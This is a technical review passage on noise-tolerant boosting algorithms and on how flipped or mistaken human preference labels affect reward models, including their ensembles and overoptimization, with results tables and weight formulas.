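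RankBoost's components probably helped as well. In the master's thesis *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, Iyer (1999) used RankBoost for film recommendations, with components that only divide the films into a preferred and a less preferred group. On search data with 45 to 136 features per document, such simple rules can't single out one document and memorize its label. They also can't fit the label locally. Mease and Wyner's results for two-leaf trees suggest this could cause trouble, but those trees had 200 training examples, while even the smaller search collections have thousands of documents.

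### From random flips to human preferences

The AdaBoost experiments randomly flipped at most 20 percent of labels, which is near the bottom of the range that annotator agreement implies for preference data. They also used tables with far fewer features than a language model's internal representation of a response. In Dietterich's experiments with trees, 5 percent wrong labels was enough to remove most of AdaBoost's advantage. If AdaBoost reward models behaved the same way, even unusually careful labeling would not preserve that advantage.

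Human slips may do less harm per wrong label than random flips because they fall more often on close pairs, where AdaBoost adds less weight. Experiments with random flips also don't show the effect of biases that annotators share, which a component model can learn.

The components may matter more than either difference. A whole language model is flexible enough to fit single pairs, but few developers could afford to train 1,000 of them, and with only a handful of rounds a boosted model may never get past the early overfitting in Mease and Wyner's simulations. Small scoring functions on top of a frozen language model need little enough compute to train for many rounds, but they are closer to the two-leaf trees, which handled noise worst when training examples were scarce.

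## Boosting algorithms built to tolerate wrong labels

AdaBoost keeps raising the weight of a pair as long as the model misranks it. Since the 1990s, researchers have built variants that limit this growth. Some cap the weight, and some lower it again once the model seems unlikely to ever rank the pair correctly. Others add extra margin to pairs the model keeps misranking, or estimate how many labels are wrong. Almost all the tests used classifiers and random label flips, so mainly the weight rules carry over to reward models.

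The table gives each pair's weight as a multiple of a tied pair's weight. BrownBoost's weights also depend on its target error, here 10 percent, and on how much of its training time is left, here half.

| Margin m | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | MadaBoost | BrownBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.65 |
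| −3 | 20 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.08 |
| −4 | 55 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.003 |

### Capping the weight

LogitBoost's weight levels off at twice its value at a tie, and MadaBoost's stops growing as soon as the margin turns negative, but neither rule limits the combined weight of the false labels. Servedio's SmoothBoost limits each example's share of the total weight. It gives every misranked example a weight of 1 and stops once the average weight falls below a chosen level κ. No example's weight can therefore exceed 1/κ times an equal share, so at a flip rate of h the mislabeled examples account for at most h/κ of the total.

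At a flip rate of 5 percent and a κ of 0.2, false labels hold at most a quarter of the weight. But κ is also the training error that SmoothBoost guarantees, so it must be below 0.5 for the guarantee to beat random guessing. At a flip rate of 25 percent, no κ below 0.5 can guarantee that false labels stay under half of the weight.

Capping helps on some data. Freund repeated Mease and Wyner's main simulation with 2,000 training examples and components that split on a single feature. At a flip rate of 10 percent, AdaBoost was wrong on 11.5 percent of new examples, measured against the true rule, and LogitBoost was wrong on 7.1 percent. At a flip rate of 20 percent, AdaBoost was wrong on 15.6 percent and LogitBoost on 11.2 percent.

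Mease and Wyner found that LogitBoost did worse than AdaBoost and that larger trees did better than small ones. Freund, however, found that two-level trees did worse than single splits with every algorithm he tried. He used ten times as many training examples as Mease and Wyner, smaller trees and half as many rounds, and neither paper shows which of these differences matters. So bounding the weights does not reliably improve results by itself.

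### Giving up on a pair

Even when weights are capped, a pair that the model has little chance of ranking correctly has at least as much influence as one it scores as a tie. Freund's 1995 boost-by-majority algorithm was the first of three that reduce such a pair's weight toward zero. It fixes the number of rounds in advance, gives each component one vote, and assumes that each component is right on an example with a probability slightly above one half. From this it calculates the probability that the finished model will misclassify the example. The example's weight is the amount by which the next vote can change that probability. An example that is three votes behind with two rounds left gets no weight, because it will stay misclassified whatever the next component does.

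Boost-by-majority is impractical because nobody knows the right number of rounds beforehand, and because a very good component counts no more than a poor one. BrownBoost, from 2001, replaces the count of rounds with a time budget that runs from 0 to 1. Each round goes as follows:

1. Calculate every example's weight from its margin and the time left.
2. Train a component on the weighted examples.
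3. Solve two equations for the component's vote and the amount of time to use up. Under the new weights the component must be no better than chance, as in AdaBoost, and the average potential, BrownBoost's version of the loss, must not change.
4. Stop when the time is used up.

At the start, the average potential equals a target error ε that the developer chooses. By the end, the potential is a step function that counts misclassified examples. Since the average never changes, a run that uses all its time misclassifies a fraction ε of the training examples, which are the ones the algorithm has stopped trying to fit.

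Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, give the potential as a formula, and its slope is the weight. If one rescales the margin to match AdaBoost's, the weight relative to a tie becomes

exp(−m) × exp(−m² / (2z²r)),

where r is the share of time left and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The first factor is AdaBoost's weight. The second pulls the weight down at large margins of either sign, and more strongly as time runs out. As ε approaches zero, z grows without limit, the second factor disappears, and BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

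The target error determines how early BrownBoost abandons a misranked pair. Such a pair weighs less than a tie once its margin is below −2z²r. With a target of 10 percent, this threshold is −3.3 at the start and −1.6 halfway through. With a target of 25 percent, which is closer to the flip rates that annotator agreement implies, it is −0.9 at the start and −0.5 halfway through. Setting a realistic target for human labels therefore makes BrownBoost ignore all but the mildest disagreements with them.

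Freund's RobustBoost (2009) uses a similar bell-shaped weight but aims for a minimum margin θ as well as a correct answer. It also shrinks the existing model's output slightly in every round, so that it can't reach that margin just by scaling up all the votes.

One argument for giving up on badly misclassified examples comes from margin theory. With high probability, a boosted classifier's error on new data is at most the share of training examples whose scaled margin is below θ, plus a term that shrinks as θ grows. An example with a margin far below θ adds no more to this bound than one just below it, but a convex loss penalizes it more. Convex losses are popular because directly minimizing the number of errors is computationally intractable in general. BrownBoost and RobustBoost use non-convex losses, so they are not guaranteed to find the minimum.

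### How well giving up works

Freund first tested RobustBoost on the 21-feature data that Long and Servedio had designed to mislead convex boosters. He trained on 800 examples with 10 percent of the labels flipped. Training error against the true labels was 24.3 percent for AdaBoost, 22.6 percent for LogitBoost and 5.5 percent for RobustBoost. With a margin goal of 0.2, RobustBoost's error fell to 0.9 percent.

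After 100 rounds, RobustBoost had reduced the weight of the examples with the largest margins to almost zero, whether or not their labels were correct. Because the false labels on these easy examples then had almost no influence, later components could correct the examples that LogitBoost classified more or less at random.

Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested higher flip rates on the same kind of data, with 1,600 training examples. The table shows the percentage of new examples misclassified, measured against their true labels.

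| Flip rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 23 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| 30% | 24 | 24 | 9 | 12 |

On an easier version of the data, with 10 percent of the labels flipped, AdaBoost's error was only 2 percent and LogitBoost's was zero. With 30 percent flipped, the error was 12 percent for AdaBoost, 11 percent for LogitBoost, and 4 and 3 percent for the two give-up algorithms.

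The gains from noise-tolerant boosting are smaller on data not designed to defeat boosting. In Freund's rerun of the Mease-Wyner simulation, RobustBoost's error was 4.3 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped and 6.5 percent with 20 percent flipped, compared with 7.1 and 11.2 percent for LogitBoost. In an earlier comparison on real datasets with artificial label noise, LogitBoost did as well as BrownBoost.

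Cheamanunkul and colleagues also used Satimage, a set of satellite image data, and measured how often the model scored a random positive example above a random negative one. Subtracting from 100 percent gives the share of misordered pairs:

| Training data | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,504 examples, no flips | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 4,504 examples, 20% flipped | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
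| 1,126 examples, no flips | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 1,126 examples, 20% flipped | 5.4% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 3.4% |

Giving up on examples helps most when there are few examples and many false labels. On the full dataset with its original labels, both give-up algorithms misordered over a third more pairs than AdaBoost, presumably because they abandoned examples that were hard but correct. This row contradicts Cheamanunkul and colleagues' statement that their algorithms were significantly better than LogitBoost in all settings.

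The results also depend heavily on the target error. On synthetic data with 10 percent false labels, a target of 8 percent left both BrownBoost and RobustBoost with a training error of 40 percent against the true labels, compared with AdaBoost's 23 percent on similar data. With a target of 12 percent, BrownBoost's error was 14 percent and RobustBoost's was zero. With 30 percent false labels, the error was 28 percent at a target of 28 percent and zero at a target of 32 percent. When the target is too low, the algorithm cannot reach it, its time variable almost stops advancing, and the falsely labeled examples never lose their weight.

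Cheamanunkul and colleagues therefore start with a target of zero and raise it slightly whenever training stalls. The tables above come from this version. Raising the target gradually suits preference data better than fixing it, because agreement rates give only a wide range for the flip rate. A fixed target would have to be guessed from that range, and training could stall if the guess were too low or would discard more of the correct labels if it were too high.

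### Slack for persistent errors

Rätsch and colleagues' regularized AdaBoost keeps the exponential loss but adds slack to the margin. The slack grows with the weight an example has accumulated over earlier rounds, so a pair that has been hard for many rounds is treated as less wrong than it is. A pair with a margin of −3 and a slack of 2 gets exp(1), or 2.7, times the weight of a tie with no slack, instead of 20 times. A constant controls the size of the slack, and setting it to zero recovers AdaBoost.

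One approach replaces AdaBoost's hard margin with a soft one. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, report results that suggest why a soft margin helps even when no labels have been deliberately flipped. LPBoost, which they describe as maximizing the smallest margin in the training set, had an error of 32 percent on both Titanic passenger data and blood donation data, compared with 20 and 24 percent for AdaBoost. The smallest margin depends on whichever example is hardest to fit, and in real data that example may well be unpredictable or mislabeled.

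However, slack goes to any pair that stays misranked, whether because its label is wrong or because it reflects a rare pattern that the components are slow to learn.

### Estimating how many labels are wrong

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong could build that rate into the loss instead of judging each pair by its margin. In *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013) tried this in the base classifiers, in the boosting algorithm, and in both together.

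The robust component is a logistic regression that allows for flipped labels. For a preference pair with flip rate h and margin m, the probability of the recorded label would be (1 − h)σ(m) + hσ(−m) instead of σ(m). This probability can't fall below h, which limits how much the model adjusts to fit a label that its scores strongly contradict. At a flip rate of 25 percent, a pair with a margin of −3 has a gradient only a third as large as that of a tied pair.

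Their boosting algorithm, rBoost, makes a similar change to the exponential loss. If both kinds of label are equally likely to be wrong, the loss becomes

(1 − h) exp(−m) + h exp(m).

The second term penalizes the model for being too sure of a label that may be false. For a fixed h, the new objective is convex because it is a sum of two convex functions, although Bootkrajang and Kabán call it non-convex. It falls outside the Long-Servedio theorem only because it rises again at large positive margins. It also does not reduce the weight of labels the model rejects. At a flip rate of 25 percent, a pair with a margin of −3 weighs 30 times as much as a tie, which is a higher ratio than under AdaBoost.

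The experiments used seven small datasets with some labels flipped, 150 rounds of boosting, and clean test labels. In the asymmetric case, the two classes had different flip rates. The table gives average errors at 30 percent noise.

| Boosting algorithm | Components | Symmetric flips | Asymmetric flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.3% |
| AdaBoost | Robust | 16.7% | 23.1% |
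| rBoost, true flip rates given | Ordinary | 19.1% | 22.0% |
| rBoost, true flip rates given | Robust | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| rBoost, flip rates estimated | Ordinary | 18.9% | 27.2% |
| rBoost, flip rates estimated | Robust | 16.9% | 23.0% |

Robust components seem to help in both columns. But when Bootkrajang and Kabán ran AdaBoost for more rounds, committees of robust and ordinary components ended up with very similar errors, and the robust ones had only improved faster. AdaBoost keeps concentrating weight on the false labels, however the component treats them. If a component also has a margin of −3 on the mislabeled pair, AdaBoost's factor of 20 and the component's factor of one third together give the pair almost seven times the influence of a tie. A noise-tolerant loss inside each boosted reward model will therefore probably not be enough.

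The gain from rBoost itself appears only with asymmetric flips. When every label has the same probability h of being wrong, the average rBoost loss equals the average exponential loss at a flip rate of 2h(1 − h), which is 37.5 percent if h is 25 percent. The new term therefore makes the model less confident but adds to the noise. With asymmetric flips, the term can make the model rely less on labels from the class that is more often mislabeled.

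When preference pairs are in random order, the labels "first is better" and "second is better" are equally likely to be wrong, so this gain disappears. A developer could group the labels by whether the annotator chose the longer response. If annotators are biased toward length, labels favoring the longer response are wrong more often than the others, and the asymmetric version could in principle correct for this. Nobody seems to have tested it.

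This approach would require knowing the two flip rates, and the last two rows of the table show that estimating them worked badly. The algorithm estimates them from probabilities based on its own output, which false labels have already distorted. Calibrating those probabilities with only 20 trusted labels reduced the error on the Banana dataset with 30 percent asymmetric noise from 23.8 to 15.7 percent, compared with 14.3 percent using the true flip rates.

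Bootkrajang and Kabán also object that developers can't tune RobustBoost by cross-validation when the labels are noisy. This objection is too strict for uniform random flips, because such flips don't change which of two models does better on average. It holds for biases that annotators share, because cross-validation favors the model that reproduces those biases.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

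Mazuelas and Álvarez compared nine boosting methods on eight datasets of 540 to 1,055 examples. The averages below are calculated from the errors they list for four of the methods.

| Method | Original labels | 10% of training labels flipped | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 3.9 points |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 3.2 points |
| XGBoost with quadratic loss | 21.4% | 23.3% | 1.8 points |
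| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 1.8 points |

XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, lost little accuracy to noise in this setting. But its error without added noise was so much higher than AdaBoost's that it was still higher on the noisy data. A small drop in accuracy under noise is therefore a poor measure of how good a method is. With the original labels, RobustBoost did slightly worse than AdaBoost on all eight datasets, with an average error of 19.5 percent. This agrees with the clean Satimage result, though RobustBoost used default settings, and tuning its target error might have closed the gap.

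RMBoost, Mazuelas and Álvarez's own method, maximizes the average margin, keeps every score between −½ and ½, and penalizes large votes. The limit on scores keeps the margin on an easy pair small, so a false label on that pair can't cause a huge loss. In effect, RMBoost uses van Rooyen and colleagues' unhinged loss with a limit on each score. Its guarantee compares it with the same method trained on clean labels. Given enough data, flipped labels make no difference if every pair has the same flip rate. The guarantee weakens as flip rates vary more from pair to pair, and they do vary among human annotators.

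The comparison with clean training also hides a weakness that RMBoost shares with the unhinged loss. On Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 0.05, RMBoost's objective favors votes that misrank the two penalizers even when every label is correct. With the default penalty, this happens once the training set has more than about 700 examples. RMBoost also scales poorly to large training sets because it must solve a linear program in every round.

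Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ITBoost* that no rule based on the current error can separate hard examples from mislabeled ones, so their method uses the history of each example's errors. After every round, ITBoost records the sign of each example's correction and measures how well the resulting string of signs compresses. It then multiplies the example's weight by a trust factor that falls from 1 for an orderly history to exp(−1), or about 37 percent, for the most erratic.

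The idea doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, because with the Bradley-Terry loss the sign of a pair's correction never changes and every history looks the same. This is also true of the logistic loss in Su and colleagues' theory, so the histories in their experiments presumably came from some other loss. Recording whether the model ranks each pair as labeled would let the histories differ, but a false label on an easy pair would then produce an unbroken run of errors, and the pair would receive full trust because that history is perfectly orderly. Su and colleagues attribute such runs to persistently hard examples, and concede that systematic label errors can't be distinguished from them without some clean data.

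The experiments on ITBoost are inconclusive. Its accuracy held up under heavy noise, but Su and colleagues tested this on only one dataset, with untuned competitors and no other booster designed for label noise. ITBoost also beat every competitor by 9 and 11 points on two datasets without added noise. Gains that large over well-established methods need independent replication.

Using a pretrained model instead of boosting may also limit the damage from wrong labels. *TabICLv2* (2026) presents a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that reads a new training set as part of its input. In one test, the researchers replaced up to half of the training labels in six low-noise datasets with random ones. If the two classes are equally common, half of the random labels match the originals, so at most about 25 percent of the labels were flipped. The foundation model tended to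 lose less accuracy than tree-based methods, including CatBoost's boosted trees with early stopping. A reward model also starts from a pretrained network, which may protect it in a similar way, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of leaving out boosting.

### Ranking losses that disregard outliers

Work on search engines brings these ideas closer to preference pairs. Carvalho, Elsas and colleagues (2008), in *Suppressing Outliers in Pairwise Preference Ranking*, replaced the convex loss of a ranker with a sigmoid,

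loss = 1 / (1 + exp(m)),

which is close to 0 for a correctly ordered pair and close to 1 for a misordered one, however large the error. The pull on a pair is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). At a margin of −3 it is 18 percent of a tie's. Gradient-boosted trees can use non-convex losses too, and *Robust-GBDT* (2023) proposes one for classification with noisy labels.

Non-convex losses have many local minima, and a model that starts from a bad point may settle in a poor one. Carvalho and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary ranker first and used the sigmoid loss only to refine it. They tested this on eight datasets covering search, email and extending lists of similar items, without flipping any labels. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one.

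The refinement improved on RankSVM, a standard ranker with a convex loss, on all eight datasets, but significantly on only four. Most gains were below 0.01. The largest, from 0.203 to 0.244 on a TREC web search collection from 2003, was not statistically significant. The gains were much larger when the refinement started from a perceptron, a simpler ranker that had made only five passes over the data, and the refined perceptron roughly matched the refined RankSVM. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the first ranker may misdirect the refinement if outliers have influenced it too strongly. The same could happen when a reward model is refined after ordinary training on noisy labels.

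Another approach changes the starting weights instead of the loss. A two-step method for search data first estimates how well each document's relevance label fits its features, assuming that most labels are right. It then gives documents with doubtful labels less weight in several algorithms, including RankBoost, and the modified versions outperformed the originals on standard test collections. With RankBoost, however, a low starting weight offers only temporary protection, because a pair that starts with a tenth of the normal weight reaches the normal starting weight once its margin falls to −2.3.

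Carvalho and colleagues also ran a simple experiment on removing suspicious pairs. They trained RankSVM on one dataset, dropped the pairs with scores below a cutoff, retrained it, and measured the result on unchanged test data. As they raised the cutoff from −15 to −4, the ranker improved. Beyond −4 it got worse, although all the pairs they were removing at that point were still ones that the first model had ranked against their labels. The worst-ranked pairs were mostly harmful, while the moderately misranked ones were still worth learning from. (RankSVM's scores have their own scale, so −4 is not a cutoff that a reward model could adopt.)

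### A rare pair and a false label at the same margin

This example uses 1,000 preference pairs for a reward model that scores computer code. Ten pairs each contrast two nearly identical functions, one of which has a security hole, and the annotators correctly preferred the safe one. The model has not learned to recognize the hole and scores the unsafe function higher for its tidier style, which gives these pairs a margin of −3. Another 40 pairs also have a margin of −3, but only because the annotators chose the wrong answer. Of the rest, 500 are close to a tie and 450 have a margin of +3. The last three columns show each group's share of the total weight, using the same BrownBoost settings as in the first table.

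| Group | Pairs | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security hole, correct label | 10 | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Wrong label | 40 | 53% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Close to a tie | 500 | 33% | 78% | 99% |
| Easy, correct label | 450 | 1% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The false labels have four times the total weight of the security pairs in every column, because there are four times as many of them and the margins are equal. Any function of the margin scales both groups' weights by the same factor, so protecting the model against the 40 false labels also removes some or all of what it could learn from the ten good ones.

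A later component is more likely to learn to recognize the security hole if doing so gives it a larger advantage than chance typically would. Under AdaBoost's weights, a component that recognizes the hole and scores everything else equally gains an advantage of 13 percent, while one that ranks pairs at random typically gains or loses about 9 percent. Under LogitBoost's weights, the advantage is 3 percent and the typical chance result is 4 percent. Under BrownBoost's, the advantage is 0.2 percent and the typical chance result is again about 4 percent, so training would almost certainly miss the pattern. Only AdaBoost has a fair chance of finding it, but the same weighting puts over half of the weight on mistakes.

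A second annotator can provide information beyond the margin to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Only one in five of the pairs at a margin of −3 has a correct label. If a second annotator with a 25 percent error rate confirms the label, the chance that it is correct rises from 20 to 43 percent, and a second independent confirmation raises it to 69 percent. These extra labels are affordable because only 50 pairs need them, but they don't help against biases the annotators share.

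Shared biases also cause the give-up rules to discard correct labels. Once a model has learned the annotators' preference for long answers, the pairs with large negative margins are often those in which a careful annotator preferred a short, correct answer. AdaBoost would raise the weight of these pairs, but BrownBoost and RobustBoost would give up on them, along with the labels of people with unusual but consistent preferences. Nobody has measured this effect in a boosted reward model, but it follows from the weight rules.

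## Reward models trained on deliberately flipped preferences

The closest tests of boosting on wrongly labeled preferences use reward models made of boosted decision trees, which still performed well when many labels were wrong. But these tests are weak evidence about AdaBoost, because they used a mild form of boosting and most of the wrong labels were on close pairs.

### Boosted trees on frozen embeddings

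A language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers called an embedding. If developers leave the language model unchanged and use its embeddings as input, they can train a small reward model on top in minutes. Sun and colleagues did this in more than 12,000 runs with three kinds of reward model, only one of which uses boosting:

- a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss
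- a similar network trained as a classifier
- a classifier made of boosted trees, built with LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program

Each classifier takes a single response as input and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are the response's score.

Sun and colleagues labeled pairs of responses with an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and added errors. If the true scores of two responses differed by d, the label was correct with probability σ(βd), so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. Six values of β gave between 5 and 38 percent wrong labels. For each value, they trained a new reward model on 40,000 pairs, used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and measured how much this raised the true score.

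As the share of wrong labels rose, the classifiers' performance fell less than that of the Bradley-Terry network, which did better only when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong. At β = 1, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. If the true scores are normally distributed, about 29 percent of labels are wrong at this setting, which is within the range for human annotators.

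Sun and colleagues draw this conclusion about both classifiers together, so it can't be attributed to boosting. The classification task itself may explain the pattern. Suppose that two random responses compete and the better one always wins. In a quarter of pairs, both responses are better than the median, so the loser looks like a winner. In another quarter, both are worse, so the winner looks like a loser. Even perfect labels therefore contradict the best possible classifier 25 percent of the time. Flipping 38 percent of the pairs at random would raise this share only to 44 percent. For a model that compares the two responses directly, the share would rise from 0 to 38 percent. A classifier thus loses some information even with clean labels, which leaves less for noise to remove.

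The trees also had several protections that AdaBoost lacks. LightGBM's standard loss for two classes is logistic, so an example whose label contradicts the model's prediction gets at most twice the weight of one where the model gives both classes equal probability. By default, LightGBM also puts at least 20 training examples in every leaf, so a single false label can't have a leaf to itself. It builds 100 trees and shrinks each one's contribution to a tenth. Sun and colleagues describe their settings only as a default setup, but if they kept these values, their trees had little opportunity to memorize individual false labels.

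The researchers did not try boosted trees with the Bradley-Terry loss, because they considered a neural network the only workable choice for it, but gradient boosting also works with that loss. Such a model would have shown whether the trees or the classification task made the difference.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues varied how close the paired responses were in true score. They ranked ten responses to each prompt by true score and compared only the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the true score at all. Comparing the best response with the worst fixed this. Comparing responses to different prompts also helped a lot, because their true scores tend to be further apart. Randomly chosen pairs from one prompt were on average about as close as the two middle responses, so ordinary preference datasets probably contain many comparisons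 from which a reward model learns little, with or without boosting.

Small models trained on embeddings have also done well against fine-tuned language models when many labels were wrong. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, compared the two approaches on 500 to 10,000 preference pairs, with about 45, 40, 30 or 5 percent of the labels wrong. With the noisiest labels, the small models matched or beat reward models built from GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. With more and cleaner labels, the Gemma reward model did better on helpfulness but not on harmlessness. A small model has less capacity to memorize false labels, which would explain its advantage at high noise, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

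### How a single reward model copes with flips

The effect of boosting has to be judged against that of noise on an ordinary reward model. Random flips weaken the training signal without reversing it. When the scores of two responses are tied, every label pushes them apart with a force of ½. If a share f of the labels is flipped, the average push is

½(1 − f) − ½f = ½(1 − 2f),

which still points the right way as long as f is below one half. The cost is that the model needs more data. As a rule of thumb for labels that are only weakly predictable, n pairs with flips are worth about n(1 − 2f)² pairs without them. Flipping 20 percent of the labels in a set of 160,000 pairs leaves the equivalent of about 58,000 pairs, and flipping 40 percent leaves about 6,400. At 50 percent the value is zero, because both directions are then equally likely whatever the true preference was. No training method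 can recover a preference from such labels.

Replacing labels at random is milder than flipping them, because some replacements match the original. *Beyond Binary Preferences* used a seven-point scale with three grades in favor of each response and one for a tie. A random draw from this scale favors the wrong response with probability 3/7 and is a tie with probability 1/7. If the original labels are all correct, replacing 50 percent of them makes about 23 percent of the non-tied labels wrong. This share rises to 36 percent when 75 percent are replaced and to 50 percent when all are replaced.

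*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on three datasets, with none, 20 percent or 40 percent of the labels flipped. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from all the training sets. The last row comes from *Beyond Binary Preferences*, with the rate of replaced labels converted to a rate of wrong verdicts. That paper used an 8-billion-parameter model and a loss designed for graded labels.

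| Training data | No added noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% (20% wrong) | 64.4% (40% wrong) |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% (20% wrong) | 66.5% (40% wrong) |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% (20% wrong) | 60.6% (40% wrong) |
| HelpSteer2, graded labels | 84.3% | 75.7% (23% wrong) | 72.2% (36% wrong) |

At the heaviest noise, the reward models lost between 2 and 23 points, so no single curve describes how they respond to flips. The models that started out best lost the most. HH-RLHF already contains many wrong labels, and a model trained on it may do poorly on RewardBench mainly because the two cover different kinds of conversation, in which case extra noise makes little difference to its already low score.

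On HH-RLHF's own test set, accuracy fell from 68.1 to 66.5 to 60.0 percent. The test labels are noisy too, which hides part of the loss. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, accuracy against the true preferences fell from about 86 to 83 to 70 percent. If the training labels also had a natural error rate of 25 percent, flipping 40 percent of them raised the total to 45 percent. By this estimate, the reward model still ranked about 70 percent of pairs correctly after training on those labels, so it averaged out many of the errors.

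The scores in the last row should be read with caution. The model trained entirely on random labels scored 53 percent overall, close to chance, but 67 percent on RewardBench's reasoning section. Random labels can't have taught it to recognize good reasoning, so differences of several points between noise levels may be luck. The paper describes performance with 25 percent of labels replaced as matching the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, another test set, where accuracy was 65.5 percent compared with 65.4 for the baseline, but on RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3 to 80.4 percent.

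RewardBench accuracy also imperfectly predicts how useful a reward model is, even without added noise. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, trained a Bradley-Terry reward model from Qwen3-8B. It scored 86.3 percent on RewardBench, compared with 78.1 percent for the original Qwen3-8B acting as a judge, but scored slightly lower than the original on RM-Bench, at 70.3 compared with 71.0 percent. They then used the reward model to pick the best of eight responses from a smaller model. Its picks won 14.7 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, compared with 14.2 percent for random picks. Despite its 8-point gain on RewardBench, the reward model was barely better than random at choosing these responses, so a similar fall caused by noise could matter more or less than it appears to.

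### Parallel ensembles and overoptimization

The more serious damage from wrong labels may appear only when a language model is optimized against the reward model. The language model's responses score higher and higher, but at some point their true quality stops improving and may decline, because the model has learned to produce responses that score higher than they should. This is called overoptimization. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, true quality rose throughout training when the reward model had been trained on clean labels, but deteriorated when it had been trained on noisy ones.

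Choosing the best of 500 responses is a simple form of the same problem, since the highest-scoring response tends to be both good and overrated. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve and that the reward model's errors are independent of quality and have the same variance. A perfect reward model would pick a response about 3.0 standard deviations above average, while the noisy one picks a response that is on average only 2.1 above. Averaging the scores of ten reward models with independent errors raises this to 2.9. If half of the error variance is common to all ten, averaging raises it only to 2.4, and adding more models hardly helps.

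Coste and colleagues tested this idea on language models in 2023. They trained five reward models in parallel on the same pairs, with different random seeds, and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25 percent of the labels flipped. Besides averaging the five scores, they tried two more cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed.

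With and without flipped labels, the cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimization when the reward models picked the best of many responses, and they improved true quality by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. The 70 percent figure is a maximum over all these conditions, so it doesn't measure the harm done by label noise. All five models were trained on the same false labels. Averaging can remove errors that depend on how each model fit those labels, but not errors that the labels caused in all five.

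In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues repeated the test by averaging ten LightGBM boosted-tree models, and separately ten small neural networks, at the same four error rates as before. They trained 12,000 models in less than one day on a single server without graphics processors. Averaging improved the results significantly. The gain was generally larger for LightGBM, and it shrank when fewer than 5 percent of the labels were wrong.

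This is the best sign so far that label noise affects boosted reward models in particular. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models, so the LightGBM models must have had more of these than the networks. Since the gain shrank with clean labels, much of this error probably came from the noise. But even without boosting, decision trees vary more than neural networks from one training sample to the next, because a small change in the data can alter a split near the top and everything below it. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with unboosted trees.

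With default settings and so few examples, LightGBM training involves no randomness, so ten models trained on the same data would be identical and averaging them would change nothing. The ten models must therefore have differed in their data or settings. If each was trained on its own sample of labeled pairs, the ensemble learned from up to ten times as many labels as a single model, and some of its advantage came from the extra labels.

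### Averaging compared with reweighting

Every model in a parallel ensemble trains on data with the original flip rate, while AdaBoost raises the effective flip rate for later components. In the earlier example, one update raised it from 25 to about 35 percent. By the rule of thumb for flipped labels, the second component learns about a third as much as the first from the same pairs. When the first component was more accurate, the rate rose to 44 percent, and the second would learn only about 6 percent as much.

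In a single reward model, correct labels have more influence than false ones because they outnumber them, but AdaBoost's reweighting gives the two groups nearly equal total weight. This contrast is inferred from the weight formula, since none of these experiments trained an AdaBoost reward model on flipped preferences. The LightGBM results don't contradict it, because the logistic loss and the concentration of errors on close pairs both limit how much the weights shift.

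The choice of loss could strongly affect how much weight false labels get when boosting starts from an ordinary reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also trained a plain Bradley-Terry model on HelpSteer2 without added noise. The model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, with an average margin of −3.8 and the worst margins near −20. If boosting started from this model's scores and false labels had similar margins, the exponential loss would give a pair at the average margin about 46 times the weight of a tie, and a pair at −20 nearly 500 million times the weight. A few false labels could then carry almost all the weight in the next round. The model trained on graded labels misranked only 282 pairs, with an average margin of −0.5 and none beyond −2.5, where the exponential weight is about 12 times that of a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, no pair from either model would weigh more than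 twice as much as a tie.

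## Raising or lowering the weight of pairs a reward model gets wrong

Boosting can help only if a model can learn something useful from the pairs it gets wrong. Researchers can test this without training a sequence of models, by changing the weight of those pairs when training a single model. Some builders of reward models have given hard pairs more weight. More recent work on noisy preferences mostly gives them less weight or corrects the labels.

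### Focal losses

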